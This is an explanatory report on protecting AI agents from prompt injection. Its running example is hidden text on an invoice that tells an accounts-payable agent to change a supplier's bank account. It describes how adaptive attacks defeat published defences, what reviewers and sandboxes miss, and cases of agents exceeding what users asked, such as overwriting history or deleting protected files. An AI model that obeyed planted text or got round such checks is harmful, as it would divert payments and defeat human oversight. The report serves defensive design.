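| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
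| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unwanted actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under their rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions without affecting any task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

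The results for automated review are also discouraging, because flagging unwanted actions doesn't help much if people approve them anyway. The model flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people still approved 46.1% of them.

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked a share of unwanted actions 20.1 percentage points lower than those who approved each action. The gap between rule-writing and automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, though the results were similar without them. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time over the simulated day once Yan counted setup time.

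No real money or data was at stake, and each rule covered a very broad category. A user who wants the assistant to book a taxi but not buy a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending. Accounts payable allows more precise rules, such as refusing any payment above the order's unpaid balance. The company can also write these rules itself, so the clerk doesn't have to decide each case.

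### Five requests or five hundred

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking a person more often can make a system less safe. The evidence is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part. A filter scores 125 coding-agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

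r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer can handle C requests without making mistakes, then tires and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, 57% of dangerous actions get through if the filter sends the reviewer everything. The best setting sends the reviewer 64% of actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through.

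This result follows from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. Anthropic's testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, far from the perfect reviewer Turan assumes.

A worked example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a company's agents make 500 requests a day, of which ten are harmful and spread evenly through the day. One reviewer could see all 500. Or a filter could choose five for the reviewer and let the other 495 run. The table gives the average number of harmful requests the reviewer would catch:

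| Assumed attention | Sees all 500 | Sees five, four of them harmful | Sees five chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly like Anthropic's testers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Follows Turan's formula with C = 25 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

A reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. With one harmful request in the first 50 and nine later, the reviewer catches an average of 1 × 0.17 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.62 of the ten. With five requests, four of them harmful, the reviewer catches an average of 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 of the four.

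Asking less often therefore helps only if the filter chooses well. Even then, it makes almost no difference if approvers are only as attentive as the testers, who missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh. The company therefore also has to make each request easier to judge. In the version with a good filter, six harmful requests still run without anyone seeing them, so the company also needs fixed rules to block as many as possible.

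### Automatic approval inside a sandbox

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent can work freely inside it and has to ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use of Claude Code, though this figure doesn't measure harm.

The reduction is safe only if the sandbox is correctly configured to limit both file access and network connections. A hijacked agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, and one with open file access can break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

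Even a correctly configured sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and an agent can leak data through any connection the sandbox permits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some involving permitted outgoing connections. Sandboxes can also be too strict. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't suit the work, for instance because it blocked a legitimate test or build. The software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the sandbox off.

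For accounts payable, a sandbox suits the sub-agent that extracts text from PDFs, because that sub-agent needs one file and no network access. A sandbox does little to protect payments, because an agent might well reach the payment service through a Model Context Protocol server. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not those servers.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them as a batch. Their filesystem, YoloFS, still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user. Accounts payable already has a similar check in the daily payment batch, provided the batch shows the account numbers.

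### Review by another model

The automated reviewer in Anthropic's test is Claude Code's auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan now start in this mode, so a company may be relying on it without having chosen it. Administrators can set a different default.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version decides which actions to allow. Fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading a file. For most other actions, a model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

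The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps injected text away from the reviewer and prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

However, the reviewer can't check where a value came from. With invoice 1042, it would see the clerk's request to process invoices and a call to `update_supplier` with a new account number. It might block the call because the clerk never mentioned bank details. But if the clerk had asked the agent to make any bank changes that suppliers had sent in, the reviewer couldn't tell a genuine account number from the attacker's.

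In an early evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

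Reviewers that read only the text of a command can also miss harmful side effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. With auto mode's own reviewer, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced that reviewer with their own system, Caper, harm fell to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and shows those effects to a second model before keeping or undoing them. Both reviewers used an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

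Caper also blocked only 2.0% of harmless tasks that used identical commands. But it can't undo anything that leaves the container, so a company can't try out a payment this way unless it has a test copy of the payment system. Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks with code designed to behave well during the trial run.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded in three or four out of five runs with each of three attack set-ups, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Heaton (2026) argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that both results can be honest because the first covers only a fixed set of attacks.

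Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For accounts payable, it would be sensible to let an automated reviewer refuse tool calls but never release a payment or change a bank account. Fixed rules would handle routine calls, and a person would review only the few that remain.

### What the screen should show for a change of bank details

The person who sees those few requests needs more than a short description. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Many of these looked acceptable on their own and broke the user's instructions only when combined with earlier steps.

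| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because the range of plausible effects includes zero. A reviewer who did as well as the volunteers with the last screen would catch about three of the four harmful requests in the worked example, up from 0.7. That may be optimistic, since half of the study's requests were harmful, which may have made the volunteers suspicious.

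Better screens also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, reading 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours, while reading five would take less than three minutes.

Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined consequence, and linking each claim to evidence, with any gaps clearly marked. In the example company, the agent can't change bank details, so its call to `update_supplier` fails. The software could then open a change request for whoever looks after supplier records. That should preferably be someone other than the clerk who is trying to finish the morning's invoices. The screen could show:

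| Item | What the person sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule | "Change bank details only after calling a number already on file." | Company policy, word for word |
| Exact change | Supplier 17's current and proposed account numbers, both in full | Supplier database and the tool call |
| Origin | The new number appears only in the PDF attached to invoice 1042. The clerk asked only to process invoices. | Event log, with links to the PDF and the clerk's request |
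| Consequence | The 4,800 euros for invoice 1042, and every later payment to supplier 17, will go to the new account. | Payment records |
| Missing evidence | Nobody has recorded a call to supplier 17 about this change. | Call log |

As with the payment approval, software outside the model should fill in every line, and the approval should cover only the change shown on the screen. Any text from the PDF should be marked as a quotation, so that the attacker's words don't look like the company's.

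Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, so this screen should have no "always allow" button. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Here, the person could have one button to refuse the change but let the agent carry on with the invoice, and another to refuse the change and put the invoice on hold, which is better if they suspect fraud.

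The approve button should stay inactive until the approver has called supplier 17 and recorded who confirmed the new account. The screen should show the phone number from the supplier record, because an attacker who can falsify the account number on an invoice can also falsify the phone number.

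## Training the model to rank instructions by source

An approval screen can stop a forged change of bank details only after the model has proposed it. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy so that text like the line of white text on invoice 1042 never prompts the model to propose a change.

### The ranking and the first training method

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the ranking at OpenAI. They argued that models fall for prompt injection largely because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. Agent software already labels each message with a role, so each role can have a rank:

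| Role | Example in accounts payable | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The company's standing instructions to the agent | Highest |
| User message | The clerk's request to process the morning's invoices | Middle |
| Model output | The agent's own earlier messages and tool calls | Lower |
| Tool output | The text of invoice 1042 | Lowest |

OpenAI later added a developer message between the system and user messages, so that its own rules outrank those of a company building on its models.

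A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with the higher-ranked ones. If a company sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction and carry on, or refuse if it can't carry on.

To create training examples of compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For examples with conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

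The researchers were stricter with tool output, and treated every instruction in it as one the model should ignore. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, planted instructions in web search results, and the first model learned to give the answer it would have given without them. The researchers left injections from other tools out of the training so that they could test whether the model would resist those too.

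After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are user prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The strict rule for tool output doesn't fit every document. An invoice may include instructions to pay within 30 days and quote the invoice number, and the clerk wants the agent to follow both. Ranking instructions by source also doesn't establish which statements are true. The white line includes the claim that supplier 17 has a new account number. A model could ignore the order to update the record but still treat the claim as true, and then use the new number when the clerk asks it to pay the supplier.

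### What counts as a conflict

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy role i's instructions, then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common.
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none.

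The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and otherwise skips it.

Suppose the example company's standing instructions say only that the agent processes invoices. The clerk asks it to process the morning's batch, and the white line contains an instruction to update the account number first. One response can satisfy all three, so a model that applied this procedure literally would change the bank details. If the standing instructions also prohibit changing bank details, the white line conflicts with them and the model ignores it.

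OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, closes this gap in principle. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Spec as giving tool output no authority to issue instructions by default. A company should still write down its prohibitions, because an explicit rule leaves the model less to infer.

### Training against an attacker that keeps adjusting

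Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks, to avoid three problems. A model may fail a test because the task itself is hard, so the tasks are very simple, such as including the word "kiwi" in the answer or keeping a PIN secret. A second model used as the judge may make mistakes that the first learns to exploit, so a short program checks each answer instead. A model may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, some tasks only look forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and the model fails them if it refuses.

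The attacks change as the model learns:

1. An attacker model with no safety guardrails receives the higher-ranked instruction and writes a lower-ranked message intended to make the trained model break it.
2. The attacker tries the message on the current version of the model, sees whether it worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. The model answers the final message several times, and training rewards the answers that pass the check.

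Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. In this table, higher is better:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

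Training on tasks about words and PINs also made the model better at ignoring planted instructions to send malicious emails, though its ordinary answers got slightly worse. Leaving out the tasks that only look forbidden raised average robustness to 95.7% but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attacks. Successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model, and 7.1% when a copy of the trained model also checked each answer.

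The researchers also trained an attacker model against the finished defender, which could no longer learn. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout its training, though the answer-checking copy slowed its progress considerably. An attacker who can practise on a fixed model therefore remains a threat even after this kind of training.

### Five ranks and larger penalties for worse violations

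A company may need more than three or four ranks. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use five, numbered from 0 (the highest). In order, these are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for a particular user, the user's message, and data or tool output.

Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. Here, the good answer follows the higher-ranked instruction and the bad one follows the lower. Standard DPO treats all violations as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger add a margin, δ, that is larger for more serious violations:

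loss = −log σ(β × Δr − δ)

δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

Here i is the level that should take priority and j is the level that conflicts with it. Δr measures how far training has shifted the model from its starting point towards the good answer and away from the bad one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The larger δ is, the further the model has to shift before the loss becomes small.

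For accounts payable, the margins would be:

| Conflict | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice text against a platform rule | 0.3 × 4 × 4 | 4.8 |
| Invoice text against the company's system prompt | 0.3 × 3 × 3 | 2.7 |
| System prompt against a platform rule | 0.3 × 1 × 4 | 1.2 |
| Invoice text against the clerk's request | 0.3 × 1 × 1 | 0.3 |

Following an invoice's instructions over the clerk's counts as the mildest violation, although it could cost the company thousands of euros. The margin is nine times larger if the invoice's instructions conflict with the system prompt, which is another reason to put the ban on changing bank details there.

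Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on conflicts between every pair of levels:

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Margin based on distance alone | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Margin based on distance and rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |

The untrained model gave an empty answer to about half the conflicts, which makes its score look worse. The full margin resolved only slightly more conflicts than standard DPO, and each result comes from a single training run. The drop in refusals is more substantial. Accuracy also depended on how far apart the conflicting levels were. The best version resolved 97.5% of conflicts between the top and bottom levels but only 71.9% of those between neighbouring levels, such as the clerk's request and the invoice.

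The model also received a separate signal with each token, marking that token's level. When Bolliger and Jäger removed this signal from the version based on distance alone, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They think the model could still detect that the prompt had labelled parts but could no longer identify which parts to obey, so it tended to refuse.

They did not test their method on agents that take actions or against attacks designed to defeat it. Other researchers have since built a benchmark for agents that uses up to 12 ranks, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). That paper extends the training to images, which matters for accounts payable because many invoices arrive as scans and earlier work on the hierarchy covered only text.

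### Steering a model while it runs

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also adjust the model without retraining it, changing how much weight it gives each instruction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, V-Steer.

As a language model reads a prompt, it stores a list of numbers called a value vector for each token. Components called attention heads combine these vectors to help choose the next token. V-Steer measures how much the higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions each contribute, through each head, to the first token of the answer. In heads where the lower-ranked instructions contribute more, V-Steer scales down their value vectors and scales up those of the higher-ranked instructions. It makes this change once, before the model starts writing, so it adds almost no time to generating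 the answer.

The tests used simple conflicts, such as a system message that requires English and a user message that requires French. In one version, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system message 4.9% of the time. Adding a sentence telling the model to always follow this constraint raised the rate to 31.7%, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0%. Without steering, the rates were below 18% for all models and settings in this test.

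V-Steer requires the conflicting parts of the prompt to be identified. In an invoice with hidden text, nobody knows where the attacker's instruction is. The software could reduce the whole invoice's influence on the model, but the model might then read the amount and order number less reliably.

The method can also reverse a ranking. In another test, the user's message contained conflicting demands, such as one from a chief executive and one from an intern. Zeng and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B towards the intern, and it followed the chief executive 15.9% of the time instead of 42.5%. Steering therefore pushes the model towards whatever ranking the software gives it, even if the labels are wrong.

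### When the agent's software applies the wrong label

Training depends on labels in the same way. The model receives the role the software assigned to the text, which may not match the text's actual source. In tests on six coding agents, He and colleagues found that text first read from a file could come back labelled as a user or system message. Models and automatic reviewers then often accepted instructions they would otherwise have rejected.

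Software can mislabel the source of an instruction when it builds a new context for the model. If an invoice agent hands work to a sub-agent, the software may present the task as a user message, although the agent wrote it and may have copied part of it from an email. The same problem can occur when the software later sends saved goals or scheduled jobs back to the agent. The model follows the instruction hierarchy correctly in these cases, so more training in it won't help.

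Developers can give text the wrong rank by putting it in the wrong part of the model's input. In Anthropic's interface, tool results go in specially marked blocks inside user messages. A developer who instead pastes in an invoice as an ordinary user message gives it the clerk's rank. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to put third-party text in the user message rather than the system message. That separates it from the developer's instructions, but in accounts payable it would still give the supplier the same rank as the clerk, so invoice text should stay in the tool role.

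According to He and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex gives the instruction file `AGENTS.md` the same rank as the user, while two other coding agents, Kimi and OpenCode, rank it above the user. A company should find out which files its agent loads as instructions, and prevent both outsiders and the agent from editing them.

Whenever the software builds a new context, it should record where each piece of text came from and give copied text no higher rank than the original. It should accept approvals only from the approval service, never from a sentence in the conversation.

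### What happened when attackers adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which were tuned to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks' success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

The attack programs worked in a loop. They wrote candidate attacks, scored the results, kept the most promising ones and revised them. Some used a language model to rewrite the text, and others trained the attacking model as they went. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. The defences were of four kinds:

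| Kind | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers or repeated instructions to keep the model on its task | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% against RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign; 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
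| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the tests differed between defences, so the table can't show which defence is best. The comparison with fixed attacks is more useful. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

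One effective attack used wording that Mellafe Zuvic also tested, which presents the malicious action as part of the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this attack, because the model treats the malicious action as part of that request.

These rates do not mean that 95% of malicious emails would succeed. The attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and the programs that attacked the filters had access to the filters' scores. A criminal who emails invoices to a company gets much less feedback, but could practise on the same model and filter before sending anything.

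On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A company that tests its agent only with automated attacks could therefore miss attacks that would work.

All 12 defences depend on how a model reacts to the attacker's text, so the results don't show that an attacker could get past a rule enforced by ordinary software, such as one that refuses every call to `update_supplier`.

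To explain why the training defences failed, Nasr and colleagues compare them with image-recognition models. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave those models little lasting protection, but generating new attacks during training helped. IH-Challenge later used this second method to train the instruction hierarchy, which may be why human attackers succeeded in only 11.7% of their assignments. But its trained attacker also kept improving, and AutoDojo has since applied tuned attacks to AgentDojo's office tasks.

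### Current rates and why they differ

Newer models do much better on published tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

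Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. But it warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so the July figures describe an older model. A company should check the results for the exact version it plans to use.

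An enterprise should check which test produced a model's injection failure rate. GPT-5-Mini failed 56% of OpenAI's internal injection test and 12% of CyberSecEval 2. After IH-Challenge training, it failed none of the internal test and 9% of CyberSecEval 2, which reversed which test was harder for it. Neither test gives the model's true injection rate, because each result depends on the attacks in the test.

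The attack surface, where the agent encounters the attacker's text, also matters. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, while an agent that operates a computer reads the screen and clicks. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in both settings without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so attacks on the deployed product may succeed less often.

The plausible invoices in *Render Before Reading* suggest that good results in those settings may not carry over to an invoice mailbox. The company therefore needs to test its agent with the kinds of documents and tools it uses.

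### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how far real results can depart from this formula. The last column of the table comes from a simple model in which 63% of scenarios are weak, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% never fail:

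| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent | Weak and strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

For ten attempts, the independent formula gives 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%. The mixed model gives 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or about 34%. For 100 attempts, the independent formula predicts that almost every scenario will fail, but more than a third did not.

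Real scenarios probably don't divide neatly into two groups, and other mixtures could fit these three figures, but some scenarios must be much weaker than others. In the simple model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 54% of the time in a weak scenario and never in a strong one. The average success rate of 4.7% per attempt matches neither group's rate, and a company can't tell from it which group its own agent resembles.

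The formula also predicts a higher rate than the one reported for Opus 5. At 0.2% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time, but the reported rate is 2.0%. The IH-Challenge study also shows why the rate for one attempt can mislead. Only 0.4% of human attackers' attempts against the trained model worked, but the attackers averaged 52 attempts per assignment and succeeded in 11.7% of assignments.

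Attackers can also spread their attempts across companies. Suppose a criminal sends 15 malicious invoices to each of 100 companies, and the published rates apply to their agents. The criminal would succeed at an average of two companies if all 100 used Opus 5, and at 20 if all 100 used GPT-5.6 Sol. At those companies, the model would propose the change of bank details, and only a control outside the model could stop it.

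## Enforcing ranked policies outside the model

A trained instruction hierarchy relies on the model to rank instructions, which it sometimes does incorrectly. A policy hierarchy ranks the company's rules about tool calls, and ordinary software applies them at the enforcement point. If the rules forbid a change of bank details, the software will refuse it however often an attacker gets the model to propose it.

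### Four layers of rules

The example company could arrange the rules for its accounts-payable agent like this:

| Layer | Who sets it | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Directors | Agents may read invoices, orders and supplier names, and propose payments. No agent may change bank details. |
| Department | Head of finance | No payment may exceed 10,000 euros or the order's unpaid balance. |
| Agent's role | The agent's owner | The invoice agent pays suppliers, never staff. |
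| User's task | Software, from the clerk's login and request | Northern region, up to 5,000 euros, and only invoices in this morning's batch |

A call has to satisfy every layer. If C, D, R and T are the sets of calls that the four layers allow, the agent can make only the calls in C ∩ D ∩ R ∩ T. A lower layer can therefore remove calls from those the higher layers allow, but it can't add any.

The agent can therefore propose 4,800 euros for invoice 1042. It can't propose 7,000 euros for another invoice, because the clerk's limit is lower than the department's. It also can't change a bank account, even if the head of finance writes a rule allowing it.

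### How a policy engine combines them

A policy engine is software that compares a request with written rules and returns a decision. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, each rule either permits or forbids an action. Cedar's engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and one matching `forbid` overrides every matching `permit`, regardless of the order of the rules (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

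The four layers might look like this in Cedar:

```
// Company
permit (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action in [Action::"read_invoice", Action::"get_order",
                   Action::"get_supplier", Action::"propose_payment"],
        resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"update_supplier", resource)
when { principal is Agent };

// Department
forbid (principal, action == Action::"propose_payment", resource)
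when { context.amount > 10000 || context.amount > context.unpaid_balance };

// Agent's role
forbid (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"propose_payment", resource)
when { context.payee_type != "supplier" };

// User's task
forbid (principal, action == Action::"propose_payment", resource)
unless { context.amount <= 5000 && context.region == "north"
         && resource in Batch::"this-morning" };
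```

The white line on invoice 1042 can't add a permission, because the engine loads its rules from files that neither the agent nor an outsider can edit. But the rules also depend on the facts in `context`. The amount comes from the agent's call, while the unpaid balance, payee type and region must come from company records. If the software copied the unpaid balance from the invoice, the attacker could set it to any value.

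Only the company layer contains a `permit`. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` matches and no rule forbids it, so a `permit` in a lower layer could widen the agent's authority. For example, if the head of finance added a `permit` for `release_payment`, which the company's rules don't mention, Cedar would allow the call. The company can prevent this by accepting only `forbid` rules from the lower layers, or by evaluating each layer separately and requiring all four to allow the call.

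*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway built on Cedar that uses the first approach. The owner of a data source sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it. The gateway identifies the agent from information the platform supplies, never from the agent's own arguments. Otherwise an agent could hide its identity, escape its narrower rules and get everything the owner allows. A company using this design should refuse calls from unregistered agents.

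Open Policy Agent is another open-source engine, with a language called Rego. Rego leaves it to the author to decide how permissions and refusals combine, so the company has to write the precedence itself:

```
default allow := false
allow if { company_permits; not any_layer_forbids }
```

Developers can easily choose the wrong default for requests that no rule covers. *Brain API* (2026), a system for managing several policy engines together, originally allowed anything that no rule forbade. Its developers found that, under this default, translated Cedar policies would have admitted every request that no `forbid` rule matched. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), the Cedar rules for a clinical agent begin with a `permit` for every action, so Cedar no longer refuses requests by default.

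Cedar can also compare two versions of a policy before the new one takes effect, using the same kind of solver as Progent. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, someone rewrites a rule that stops interns creating to-do lists. The solver finds that the new version would also stop them viewing the lists they own.

Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. With the gateway, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some of the successes without the gateway had broken the rules. The share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

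In four trials, the agent still worked out an exact value that the gateway had withheld, and in another it learned something from the number of rows returned. The evaluation didn't cover production write controls or lasting human approvals, so it is better evidence about protecting data than about controlling payments.

### Rules about where information came from

A rule that checks each tool call separately can miss an attack that spans several. Suppose an agent reads a confidential price list, then an invoice with hidden instructions, and then emails the prices to a supplier. The company may allow emails to that supplier, but this one is unsafe because of what the agent read before writing it.

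FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its rules can refer to that history:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule refuses action `a` if it sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Both labels carry over to anything derived from the data, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Cedar and Open Policy Agent don't record what an action depends on themselves, but the company's software could record it and supply it as context.

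FORGE can also help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, it raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. It returned a reason with each refusal, and agents often used the reason to correct a mistake. In retail tasks, the gain was only about one percentage point.

### CaMeL makes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the agent's actions before any untrusted text arrives. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents and fills in values, but it has no tools. For invoice 1042, the program might be:

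```
text   = read_invoice("1042")
fields = reader_model("Find the order number and amount", text)
order  = get_order(fields.order_number)
if fields.amount <= order.unpaid_balance:
    propose_payment(order.supplier, fields.amount)
```

The white line reaches only the reader model. It might make that model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a call to `update_supplier` because the program is already complete. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before each tool call. One policy might require the payee to come from a purchase order.

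An attacker can still affect which branch of the program runs, for example by inflating the amount so that this program skips the payment. CaMeL also handles requests such as "do whatever the suppliers ask" poorly, because the planner has no access to what the suppliers are asking for.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a clerk pastes a phishing email into the chat, the planner receives the attacker's text as part of that request.

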